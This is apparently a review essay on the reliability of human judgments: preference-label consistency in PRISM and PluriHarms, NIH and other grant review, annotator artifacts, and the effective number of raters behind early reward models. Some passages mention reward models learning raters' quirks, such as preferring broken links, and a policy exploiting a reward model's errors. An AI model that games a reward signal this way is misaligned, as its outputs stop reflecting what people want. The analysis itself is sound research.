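PRISM compared the scores that the same person gave after very similar prompts. In 136 of 683 pairs (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. However, the pairs were matched by prompt, and the reply was also the same in only 65 of the 136. A rater who gives different scores to different replies is not being inconsistent. Of those 65 pairs, 44 also involved the same model, and their scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

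These 44 cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often. Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for their large gaps and do not say how many exact repeats received similar scores. They classify 25 of the 44 as cases where the rater had no real preference, mostly greetings and other small talk. They judged this from the content, since nobody asked the raters why their scores had changed.

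The other dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains 100 people's ratings of the same 150 prompts on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). No one rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared similar prompts. For three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. But the average scores for those two prompts differed by 15 points, so many raters apparently saw a difference between them.

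To test what happens without inconsistent raters, Ghafouri and colleagues used yet another measure. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores chosen at random

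They then split the raters at the median ratio. According to the abstract, filtering out raters with high ratios flips the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts the mean rating by more than 13 points.

The details in the paper support smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the difference between the two groups' average ratings. Since each group contains half of the raters, removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. For the verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11.3%, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11 verdicts. The headline figure appears to add the two, because 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

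Removing raters at random would also flip some verdicts. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, and nearly two thirds of the prompts come from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. If 52 of 100 raters consider a prompt harmful, removing a random half of them flips the majority verdict about a quarter of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many verdicts flip when a random half is removed, so we can't tell how many of the 17 flipped verdicts are due to consistency.

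### Better labels or only different ones

The difference in average ratings is too large to be chance, but it does not show that the consistent raters are right. The inconsistency ratio does not measure whether people change their minds. Suppose a rater scores two harmless prompts and eight about weapons, of which four are borderline and four are clearly dangerous.

| Rater | Harmless | Borderline | Dangerous | Average score | Inconsistency ratio |
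|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by topic | 10 | 90 | 90 | 74 | 0 |
| Judges by detail | 10 | 30 | 90 | 50 | about 0.8 |

Both raters could give the same scores again the next day. The rater who considers everything about weapons harmful gets a perfect ratio and the higher average score, while the one who distinguishes between prompts looks inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found the same pattern, a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and a rater's average score, and took it as evidence that inconsistent raters are more permissive. The example suggests that the measure could produce at least part of this correlation. Removing raters with high ratios might then remove people who pay attention to details.

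So the filtered labels are different, and stricter on average, but nothing yet shows that they are better. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is not enough to make a rating valid, and that it is not yet known whether filtering improves reward models. One test would be to select raters by their consistency on true repeats, then compare their labels on other prompts with those of a random group of the same size. Both sets of labels would need to be checked against an outside standard, such as experts' assessments of what an answer would enable someone to do.

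If the groups differ mainly in severity, removing raters also wastes information. Subtracting each rater's severity, as with diving judges, would keep the other information in their ratings, and choices between two replies would need no correction for severity.

For new projects, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items later and preferably in another session. The gap makes it harder for raters to remember their first answer, but any drift between sessions will then count as inconsistency. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

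That provides 100 repeats per rater. If a rater gives the same label 80% of the time, the standard error of that estimate is 4 percentage points. The paper's minimum is 15 to 20 repeats, and even with 20 the standard error is 9 points, so a team could not reliably tell this rater from one who is consistent 90% of the time.

### Paying raters to agree with themselves

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare repeats with the more common practice of having an expert check a rater's work. In their model, a rater labels a share η of the comparisons carefully and picks at random for the rest. An expert can disagree with a careful rater because their preferences differ, which makes carelessness hard to detect. On three of four preference datasets, even an ideal checker would need 100 to 500 labels per rater to reach a reasonable error rate. The fourth needed fewer because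 most of its comparisons had a clear winner.

When the same rater labels a pair twice, differences between people no longer matter. The probability of the same answer is

P(same label) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ/2 is the chance that even a careful rater gives a different answer the second time. With δ at 0.1, a rater who is always careful repeats the label 95% of the time and one who is careful on 80% of comparisons does so 86% of the time. Roughly 100 repeats are enough to distinguish them with a 5% risk of error either way.

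Counting agreements with an expert can require far more data. If the expert and a rater who is being careful each have a 70% chance of choosing the more popular reply on every pair, then the rater who is always careful agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and the rater who is sometimes careless agrees 56.4% of the time. Telling the two raters apart would take about 10,000 checks.

Liu and colleagues then ask how a company should use the results to pay raters. They consider a bonus for anyone whose consistency exceeds a threshold, and a linear contract, in which pay rises steadily with the share of repeated labels that match. They compare both with an ideal case in which the company can observe a rater's care directly. With n repeats, the company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under the linear contract. Quadrupling the repeats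 therefore cuts the loss to a quarter under the linear contract, but only to a little under half under the bonus.

The bonus does worse because it rewards extra care only near the threshold. A rater safely above it gains almost nothing from being more careful, and one far below it has little reason to try. Liu and colleagues based these results on theory and simulations and did not test the contracts on paid raters.

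The weak point is the assumption that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always chooses the longer reply can work quickly, give the same label to nearly every repeated pair and earn full pay under either contract. Paying for consistency could therefore encourage simple habits that a reward model learns easily. It also gives raters a reason to look for repeats and keep notes of their answers. A company can catch raters who always choose the left-hand reply by swapping the sides when a pair is repeated, but this won't catch raters who always choose the longer reply.

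## Grant review: how many reviewers, and does training them help?

Research funders usually ask a few experts to score each application and then average the scores. Like a company that buys preference labels, a funder can pay for more opinions on each item or try to make each opinion more reliable. Researchers have tested both options, mostly with reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

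The most discouraging result comes from a simulation of NIH review, published by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues in 2018, in which 43 experienced reviewers scored 25 real applications. The estimated ICC, the share of the variance in scores that comes from the applications, was zero. According to a university article on the study, Hamilton's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great, study suggests* (2018), each reviewer was consistent in how they scored strengths and weaknesses, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. For example, one reviewer might rate an application with three weaknesses as excellent, while another might rate it as only good.

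Differences like these arise partly because some reviewers are harsher than others, and that harshness cancels out when one person compares two items. But the reviewers didn't agree in their written critiques either, so they would probably have disagreed about which of two applications was better.

### Good applications are hard to tell apart

The NIH had funded all 25 applications, some immediately and others after revision, and any ICC falls when the items are similar in quality. In *When zero may not be zero* (2021), Erosheva, Martinková and Lee test this objection with scores for the full range of applications to two organisations. The single-reviewer ICC was 0.34 for 2,076 NIH applications and 0.37 for 72 applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences. For the average of three reviewers, it was 0.61 and 0.64. When they kept only roughly the best 70% of applications, the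 ICC dropped to about zero in both datasets.

The objection is right, but this test overstates how much it matters. Erosheva and colleagues picked the best applications using the same scores they then used to calculate the ICC. Some applications were picked because their reviewers happened to be generous, and removing all the low averages takes away variation that the calculation needs. In Pier's study, by contrast, NIH panels had already selected the applications before new reviewers scored them.

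Erosheva and colleagues put Pier's applications in about the top 18%. In a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed scores, a single-reviewer ICC of 0.34 across all applications falls to about 0.21 among those selected if a separate panel of three picks the top 18%, and to about 0.10 if the selection is free of error. The 95% confidence interval in Pier's study runs from 0 to 0.14. The narrow range of applications therefore explains much of the poor agreement, and with only 25 applications, chance may explain the rest. The study is good evidence that reviewers struggle to rank strong applications, but not that NIH review as a whole is arbitrary.

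Agreement can still be poor when some weaker applications are included. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues had 412 scientists review 48 NIH applications, half of which had failed at the first attempt. About 26 scientists scored each application. Forscher and colleagues estimate that averaging three reviewers' scores gives a reliability of only 0.2 and that reaching 0.5 takes 12 reviewers. The NIH later funded revised versions of all the failed applications, so this sample also lacked the weakest ones.

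### How many reviewers a dependable average requires

Averaging the scores of n reviewers leaves the variance due to quality unchanged and divides the rest by n, provided the reviewers' errors are independent. If r is the ICC of a single reviewer, the reliability R of the average is

R = r / (r + (1 − r)/n) = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Solving it for n gives the number of reviewers needed for a chosen reliability:

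n = R·(1 − r) / (r·(1 − R))

An analysis of over 8,000 applications to the Austrian Science Fund found a single-reviewer ICC of 0.26. To reach the usual threshold of 0.75, the fund would need 0.75 × 0.74 / (0.26 × 0.25) = 8.5 reviewers per application, or nine in practice. The table applies the same formula to other figures.

| Applications | ICC of one reviewer | Reliability of three | Reviewers for 0.5 | Reviewers for 0.75 |
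|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, all eventually funded | 0.08 | 0.21 | 12 | 35 |
| Foundation Dam, Norway | 0.18 | 0.40 | 5 | 14 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 0.26 | 0.51 | 3 | 9 |
| NIH, full range | 0.34 | 0.61 | 2 | 6 |

Forscher and colleagues' estimates imply the 0.08 in the first row. The Norwegian figure comes from Hesselberg and colleagues' 2026 study of four funders, where single-reviewer ICCs ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. These funders typically used three to five reviewers, whose average scores had ICCs of 0.50 to 0.65. Reaching 0.75 would take 8 to 14 reviewers. In 2008 an NIH working group recommended at least four reviewers per application. Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan calculated in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review* (2008) that the NIH would need substantially more to reach the precision it expected of its scores.

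A reliability of 0.5 makes decisions unstable. Suppose three reviewers with a single-reviewer ICC of 0.26 score every application and the funder accepts the top fifth. If the scores are normally distributed, only about 44% of the accepted applications would also make the top fifth with a second panel of three.

A labelling team can use the same formula, with r as the ICC of its labels, but the right number of raters depends on the purpose. With 9,000 labels, a team can label 9,000 comparisons once or 1,000 comparisons nine times. Nine labels per comparison give a much more dependable verdict, which is useful in a test set. For training, single labels on many comparisons are probably better, because a reward model learns patterns across comparisons and random errors in separate labels partly cancel. Neither removes a taste or an order effect that the raters share.

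### Are a few reviewers to blame?

Hesselberg and colleagues examined whether a few unusual reviewers, whom funders could retrain or replace, caused most of the disagreement in grant scores. They had 134,991 reviews on a scale from 1 to 7, of which 89,284 were complete enough for the main analysis. They measured disagreement as the distance between a reviewer's score and the application's average score, regardless of direction. The mean distance was 0.57 points. Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in this distance.

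The 3.1% reflects only how much some reviewers stray further from their colleagues than others do. It does not measure how much of the variation in scores is due to severity. Suppose two reviewers score every application and one always gives two points more than the other. Both are always exactly one point from the average, so stable differences between reviewers explain none of the variation in distances, even though severity causes all of the disagreement.

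Hesselberg and colleagues also tested this more directly by normalising each reviewer's scores to remove leniency and strictness. This reduced the mean distance by 0.009 points, or about 1.5%, so severity seems to be a small part of the disagreement at these funders. The rest is taste and inconsistency, which only blind replicates could separate.

Schmaling and Gallo's *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (2024) is the closest thing to a blind replicate in grant review. 605 reviewers scored short summaries of invented applications, and 83 of them scored the same summaries again two weeks later. Everyone in a group read the same text, so the ICC between the two rounds is the share of the differences between reviewers that persisted. Averaged over six scores, the ICC was 0.52 for a flawless application and between 0.31 and 0.47 for three versions with weaknesses. This suggests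 that between a third and a half of the disagreement came from lasting differences in severity or taste, and the rest from inconsistency. The estimates are rough because only 26 to 30 people rescored each flawed version.

### Small corrections can change many decisions

Johnson (2008), in *Statistical analysis of the National Institutes of Health peer review system*, seems to give reviewers' habits a much larger role. Johnson modeled differences in how reviewers score and estimated that adjusting the ratings would change 25% of the pool of funded applications. The data covered 18,959 applications and 14,041 reviewers, according to an erratum by Fang and Casadevall (2016). A news report at the time, Gawrylewski's *Tackling peer review bias*, said instead that the reviews of up to 25% of all proposals were biased. Johnson's estimate is about which applications would win funding, and a slight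 bias in every review could produce it.

Even a modest correction can have this effect, because many applications lie close to the funding line. If a funder accepts the top fifth, and the corrected scores have a correlation of 0.90 with the originals, about a quarter of the winners change. The same calculation for the largest Norwegian funder, which used about 3.5 reviewers per application, suggests that correcting for reviewer severity would replace about 7% of the winners. Johnson's larger figure may reflect real differences between the funders, but the model behind it also adjusts for how first ratings and group discussion influence the whole panel's final ratings, in addition to severity.

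Neither figure shows that the corrected decisions would be better, since nobody knows the true merit of the applications. For labelling teams, the calculation matters most when developers keep only replies rated above a cut-off, because slight differences in how harshly raters score can then decide which replies enter the training data.

### Training reviewers

The best-known success for training is an experiment in *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015), which randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch an 11-minute video about the NIH rating scale or to go without it. Those who watched it had an ICC of 0.89 and chose the correct score 74% of the time, compared with 0.61 and 35% for the others.

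However, the professors scored four one-sentence descriptions rather than actual applications. Sattler and colleagues had copied the descriptions, such as a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness, from the NIH's definitions of its scores, which the video had just explained. The experiment shows that many professors, including experienced reviewers, did not know what the scores meant and that a short video can teach them. It doesn't test whether they would then agree on how serious a weakness is, which is what the reviewers in Pier's study disagreed about.

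Evidence from real reviewing is less encouraging. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a recent review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review found only ten controlled trials of training for grant and journal reviewers, and no clear evidence that any method works.

A labelling team can still copy the easy part of Sattler's experiment, a short quiz on the instructions. The quiz would show whether raters know, for example, that a factual error should outweigh a clumsy style. The team should also check whether labels on ordinary comparisons improve, because better quiz results may not lead to better labels.

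### Telling reviewers how they compare with others

Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial at the Norwegian charity Foundation Dam, described in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, and found that feedback on reviewers' real work had little effect. They split 42 reviewers into two groups. One group received two reports comparing each reviewer's average and spread of scores with the whole committee's, while the other received a single general report on the committee's scores.

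The main analysis of scores compared about 2,000 pairs of reviews of the same proposal. On a ten-point scale, the average difference within a pair fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points in the group with individual reports and from 2.0 to 1.8 in the other group. The estimated extra effect of the individual reports was 0.17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.42, so the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit. It also can't show what would happen without any feedback, because even the general report included the distribution of the committee's scores.

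The small effect makes sense if severity causes little of the disagreement. Telling reviewers that they are too generous doesn't help them decide which proposals deserve lower scores. Such feedback would be nearly useless to raters who choose between two replies. They would learn more from seeing a few comparisons where they disagreed with most other raters, along with those raters' reasons. But this might also teach them to imitate the majority, so a team should try it on a random half of its raters first.

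A comparison group is essential because agreement can rise for other reasons. Across all the proposals in the Norwegian programme, the ICC for three reviewers rose from 0.33 to 0.43 in the year of the trial. Without the comparison group, the foundation might have credited the individual reports with the whole improvement. Of the 18 reviewers who answered a survey, 17 wanted such a report again.

### Ranking instead of rating

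Changing the question reviewers answer has produced a clearer gain than training them. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* (Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues, 2023) examined 3,156 applications to a Canadian health research programme. Reviewers first rated each application on several criteria, and the programme ranked each reviewer's applications by total score. The reviewers then adjusted the order and broke any ties. The programme converted each reviewer's ranks to percentiles and averaged them across reviewers.

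The first phase assessed the applicants, with an ICC of 0.59 for ranks and 0.54 for ratings. The second assessed the research plans of the 1,096 applicants who had advanced, with an ICC of 0.38 for ranks and 0.25 for ratings. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, R/(1 − R), where R is the ICC, grows in proportion to the number of reviewers, so five reviewers who rank are as reliable as about six who rate in the first phase and about nine in the second.

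Part of this gain comes from arithmetic, because percentiles remove differences in severity and in how widely reviewers spread their scores. A funder could make the same adjustment to ordinary ratings afterwards. Breaking ties adds information that the ratings lack, and in the first phase reviewers had to do this for 32% of their applications on average. Since the same people produced both the ratings and the ranks, Tamblyn and colleagues can't tell how well reviewers would rank applications without rating them first.

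Ranking has a drawback when reviewers see different applications. The fifth-best application in a strong batch may be better than the best one in a weak batch, but its percentile will be lower. Tamblyn and colleagues note that the programme assumed every reviewer had a similar mix of applications. That assumption is doubtful because chairs picked reviewers for their expertise.

Labelling teams can avoid this problem by having raters rank several replies to the same prompt. Ranking four replies yields six comparisons for little more reading than comparing two separate pairs. These six comparisons are less informative than six independent labels, because a rater who misjudges one reply may get three of them wrong. The rankings also still reflect each rater's taste.

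### Discussing the scores

Many funders convene a panel to discuss applications after the first scores, and agreement within the panel then rises. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), an earlier analysis of the simulated NIH review, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels that had discussed the same applications.

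Discussion therefore brought the members of each panel closer together, but it did not bring the panels closer to one another. All the applications were fairly good, which would have lowered agreement even among excellent panels, but that narrow range cannot explain why agreement rose so much within panels and not between them. A funder that looked only at scores after discussion would think its reviewers were far more reliable than they were.

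Discussion can do less harm when reviewers already agree. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found high agreement among reviewers of European fellowships and training grants. The reviewers' independent scores were close to one another and to the result of the consensus meeting, which usually involved three experts and a single proposal.

A labelling team should record everyone's independent labels before any discussion and calculate agreement from those. If five raters talk first and their errors end up with a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as accurate as the average of 1.7 independent raters. Discussion is more useful for finding out why raters disagree. If two raters interpreted an instruction differently, the team can rewrite it for everyone and test the new wording on raters who weren't part of the discussion.

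### Drawing lots among the good ones

If reviewers can't reliably rank good applications, a funder could reject the weak ones and draw lots among the rest. Pier's team suggested this, and Fang and Casadevall argue for it at length in *Research Funding* (2016). They acknowledge an analysis of more than 130,000 NIH-funded applications in which better scores went with higher productivity. But when they reanalysed the grants with scores in the best 20%, the scores predicted productivity hardly better than chance. The narrow range of quality weakens such a correlation, just as it lowers an ICC, but that is less of an objection here because the lottery would take place within that range.

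The proposal also assumes that reviewers can identify the weak applications. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications and only 33–35% of the top ones. Some of this gap comes from the scoring scale, which ran to 5.0 but counted only scores from 1.0 to 1.9 as fundable. Even two reviewers who picked scores at random would agree more often that an application was unfundable than that it was fundable. Schmaling and Gallo found that reviewers can agree on excellent work if it has no faults. Of those who reviewed the flawless summary, 55% gave it the same overall score, compared with only 29% for the summary with two kinds of weakness.

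A lottery saves effort and stops funders from treating tiny differences in scores as meaningful, but it doesn't make the choice among good applications more accurate. The equivalent in preference data is to stop forcing a winner when several raters split evenly. A developer could assign the label at random, which on average pushes the reward model towards equal scores for the two replies. Setting the target probability to one half has the same average effect without the random error. A single rater's hesitation is not enough reason to do this, because a large group might clearly prefer one reply even if that rater barely does.

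### What more agreement can cost

Both the ICC and the Spearman–Brown formula count all disagreement as error, but funders often choose reviewers because they know different things. Hesselberg and colleagues had expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists' scores were 15% further apart. Specialists may notice problems that others miss, or funders may send them the hardest applications.

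Reviewers can also agree because they use the same shortcut. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, and suggest that they may just be counting publications and past grants. Two people who count the same publications will agree, whether or not the count predicts good research. Raters who all prefer longer replies would look reliable for the same reason.

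Suppose accuracy and clarity matter equally in a reply and vary independently, each with variance 1. Each rater assesses one of them, with error variance 0.5. The table compares two pairs of raters.

| Pair of raters | Correlation between the two raters | Correlation of their average with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Both assess accuracy | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| One assesses accuracy, the other clarity | 0 | 0.82 |

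The pair of raters who never agree gives the better verdict. A team that selected raters for agreement would keep the first pair and lose the information about clarity. Disagreement becomes a problem if each reply goes to only one of the two raters, because its score then depends on which rater receives it. The team can avoid this by giving every reply to both kinds of rater or by asking each rater separate questions about accuracy and clarity.

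In a working paper on NIH review, Li (2013) finds that reviewers favour projects in their own area but are also better at judging them. Their expertise tends to improve funding decisions more than their bias harms them, so limiting their influence could make those decisions worse. A labelling team faces the same trade-off when a programmer who dislikes long explanations is also the only rater who notices that the code is wrong. The team would do better to estimate that rater's preference for short replies and correct for it than to discard the labels.

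## Small labelling teams: can a model learn its annotators instead of the task?

A programmer who dislikes long explanations does little harm to a reward model among a hundred other raters, but could shape the whole model in a team of five. Small teams are common in language research because a few good workers are easier to train and supervise than a crowd.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) gave the first clear demonstration of the risk in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* They examined three datasets used to train and test language-understanding models. For OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, online workers wrote multiple-choice questions about science and everyday knowledge. For MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote new ones that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither.

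| Dataset | Examples | Workers | Share written by the five busiest | Accuracy without the author's identity | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | 82.9% | 84.5% |

For the last two columns, Geva and colleagues trained BERT, then a leading language model, with and without a code that identified the author of each example. The code raised accuracy on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. Knowing who wrote a question should help answer it only if the writer has a habit that gives the answer away, such as usually making the correct answer the longest.

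A model may be able to recognise annotators even without the code. Geva and colleagues also trained BERT to identify the five busiest workers from the text alone. They measured success by F1 score, which is 1 if the model finds all of a worker's examples and never attributes anyone else's to that worker. The scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 for CommonsenseQA, and 0.8 for the busiest OpenBookQA worker, who had written 24% of the questions. For MNLI they stayed below 0.5.

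Finally, they tested the model on workers whose examples it had never seen, and compared its accuracy on their examples with its accuracy on a random set of the same size. For five groups of less active OpenBookQA workers, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points. Results for similar groups in the other datasets were mixed, from a fall of 9.5 points to a gain of 6.5. Some groups had written only about 44 questions, so chance alone could move their accuracy by about 7 points, but chance is unlikely to explain large falls in all five OpenBookQA groups.

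Some workers may write harder questions than others. To test this, Geva and colleagues moved 10 to 30% of the examples written by each of the five busiest workers, one worker at a time, into the training data, and removed other examples to keep its size constant. Accuracy on that worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which would not happen if the questions were only hard. Part of the gain may come from shared subject matter, if a worker wrote several questions about related facts. Accuracy hardly changed in MNLI, which is much larger and less dependent on a few people.

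These workers wrote the text that the model learned from. Preference raters usually only choose between two replies that a language model wrote, so their data contains far fewer clues to who they are. But in some projects the rater also writes the prompt. The reward model is then trained on the rater's writing alongside every choice, and could learn to apply one rater's preferences to prompts written in that rater's style.

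### The teams behind the first reward models

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that about 80 contractors compared summaries for an early reward-model project. OpenAI paid them by the hour and kept in touch through a shared chat room and video calls.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on ChatGPT's predecessor InstructGPT, describes an even smaller team of about 40. OpenAI chose them by testing how well they recognised harmful replies and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked four to nine replies, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons. Each person therefore made at least 5,000 or so comparisons on average.

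These raters agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons (±1.5). OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, and used none of their labels for training. Raters in the second group agreed with each other slightly more often, on 77.3% of comparisons (±1.3).

To test whether the reward model had learned its raters' quirks instead of the task, OpenAI divided the training raters into five groups. It trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, repeating this until it had tested on every group. The models correctly predicted 72.4% (±0.4) of the choices of raters they had trained on and 69.6% (±0.9) of the choices of raters they hadn't. A separate set of raters, outside the training pool, also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the training raters did. OpenAI concluded that InstructGPT was not simply overfitting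 to its raters' preferences. This seems right, because a reward model that had learned little except the quirks of 32 people would have done much worse on the other eight.

Anthropic's early data depended on even fewer people. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that about 20 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, supplied about 80% of the data. Anthropic assessed these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, and kept working with the ones it liked. It assumed that people who wrote well would also judge responses well. It later found that their choices matched those of its own researchers only about 63% of the time.

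The group changed during the project, and Anthropic also hired people through Upwork, a site for freelancers. If 20 people supplied 80% of the roughly 162,000 comparisons, they averaged about 6,500 each. They also wrote the prompts, so they influenced which subjects the reward model learned about.

### What a small fall in accuracy can hide

The 2.8-point fall for InstructGPT's unfamiliar raters is larger than it looks, because guessing would be right half the time. The reward model beat guessing by 22.4 points for familiar raters, and it lost an eighth of that advantage for unfamiliar ones.

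An average also doesn't show where the loss occurred. Accuracy might have been 2.8 points lower on every kind of comparison, or 40 points lower on 7% of comparisons, such as those between a list and equally good prose, and unchanged on the rest. Or it might have dropped to 50% for one of the eight unfamiliar raters and stayed the same for the other seven. A slight loss everywhere would matter little, but a reversed preference about lists could affect the format of every reply the policy writes.

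Some tastes don't affect a reward model's accuracy. Suppose raters are unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 55%. Two raters then agree 0.45 + 0.55/2 = 72.5% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's raters did. On the split comparisons, a reward model matches half of the raters whichever reply it scores higher, so it could score the list higher every time without losing accuracy.

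Testing a reward model on new raters also can't reveal a taste they share with the raters who trained it. All five of OpenAI's groups had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions. Anthropic's workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, and a test on new workers who don't check links either would not expose this.

As a different safeguard, Anthropic split its data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train a policy and the other to check the policy's replies. This can reveal whether the policy is exploiting random errors in one reward model. But if Anthropic divided the comparisons at random, the same 20 people supplied most of both halves, so both reward models would score the broken links highly.

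### The effective number of raters

The number of people in a pool says little about whose taste a reward model learns, because some of them label far more than others. Suppose rater j supplies a share s_j of the labels and has a taste t_j for lists, measured as the number of reward points by which that rater favours a list over equally good prose. To a first approximation, the reward model learns the weighted average

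learned taste = Σ s_j · t_j

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) similarly describes the reward model as fitted to the average of the raters' probabilities of choosing each reply. Raj points out that the resulting "average rater" doesn't correspond to any individual.

Now suppose that raters' tastes vary independently around the average taste of the population, with variance τ². Multiplying a taste by s_j multiplies its variance by s_j², and independent variances add up, so

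variance of the learned taste = τ² · Σ s_j²

If n raters each supply the same share, 1/n, this comes to τ²/n. An unequal pool is therefore as uncertain as an equal pool of the following size:

effective number of raters = 1 / Σ s_j²

In a hypothetical pool of 500 people, 20 supply 80% of the labels, or 4% each. Their squared shares add up to 20 × 0.04² = 0.032, and the other 480 people add less than 0.0001. The effective number of annotators is therefore 1/0.0321, or about 31.

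If raters' tastes for lists have a standard deviation of one reward point, the taste a model learns from this pool will typically differ from the population's by 0.18 points. If the population is indifferent, a difference of that size lets a list win 54% of comparisons with equally good prose. With 500 equally active raters, the typical difference is 0.04 points and the list wins 51%.

Recruiting more occasional raters barely helps. If the pool grew from 500 people to 5,000 but the same 20 still did 80% of the work, the effective number of raters would still be 31. In the pool of 500, limiting each of those 20 to 1% of the labels and sharing the rest equally among the other 480 would raise it to 300.

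The formula also gives an upper limit on the effective number of raters when only the busiest raters' total share is known. If k people supply a share S of the labels, the limit is k/S². For Anthropic's 20 workers and 80%, that is 31, and the true figure is lower if some of the 20 did much more than others. If one of them supplied 20% of all the labels and the other 19 shared 60%, it would be about 17. In the datasets that Geva and colleagues studied, the effective number of writers was at most 12 for OpenBookQA, 10 for CommonsenseQA and 67 for MNLI. The model had the most trouble recognising individual workers in MNLI, although the dataset's size may have made it less sensitive to any one of them.

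### Where the formula goes wrong

The weighted average overstates the influence of people with extreme tastes. Suppose 19 of 20 equally active raters are indifferent between a list and prose, while the last favours the list by six points. On average, the raters favour the list by 0.3 points. But a rater can't choose the list more than 100% of the time, so the list wins only 52.5% of the labels, and its fitted reward is only 0.1 points higher than that of prose.

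The effective number of raters for a whole dataset can also overstate the number for parts of it. If one person labels every question about tax, the effective number for tax is one, however many people labelled the rest. The same problem arises when raters write their own prompts, because each person writes about a different mix of subjects.

Raters' tastes may not be independent either. If the tastes of any two raters have a correlation ρ, the variance becomes

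τ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ) · Σ s_j²)

With a correlation of just 0.1, the hypothetical pool is equivalent to about 8 independent raters instead of 31. Even 500 equally active raters would be equivalent to fewer than 10, and recruiting more from the same source would never raise the figure above 10.

Working for the same vendor could make raters' verdicts correlated. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset whose raters came from two vendors. Scale AI's raters mostly judged one reply clearly better, while the verdicts of Translated's raters clustered near a tie. The vendors may have trained their raters differently, but Translated's raters also worked on different prompts, in languages other than English, and those prompts may have been easier for the models to answer well.

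A larger pool may also be harder to learn from. *PrefMoE* (2026) compared reward models for simulated control tasks, using the same total number of comparisons from pools of 10 to 100 annotators. Ordinary reward models performed worse as the pool grew, but the performance of a model with separate components for different preferences hardly changed. The larger pools were also more varied, so we can't tell from this experiment whether adding raters would hurt performance if they mostly agreed. The results suggest that a developer who recruits people with different preferences may need a reward model that can represent those differences.

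### Newer tests on unfamiliar raters

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, ran a more detailed test on PRISM and on the English part of Community Alignment, a public dataset in which people chose the best of four replies. They trained 25 reward models on each dataset, leaving each rater's data out of five of them. For each comparison, they calculated how much more probability the rater's choice got from models trained on that comparison than from models that weren't. A large difference means the models memorised the choice and could not work it out from other raters' choices.

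In Community Alignment, information about the raters was the second most useful group of features for predicting which comparisons the models would memorise. Most of this effect came from raters with at most a secondary education, whose choices the models predicted much less well when those choices were not in the training data. These raters did not differ from the others in English proficiency or topics discussed, but nearly all had joined in a second wave of recruitment meant to bring in more people with less education.

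A developer who tested only on the first wave would probably have overestimated how well the reward model worked for the second. Verhoeven and colleagues can't tell whether education itself matters or whether something else about the second wave does, because the education and wave groupings overlap almost entirely.

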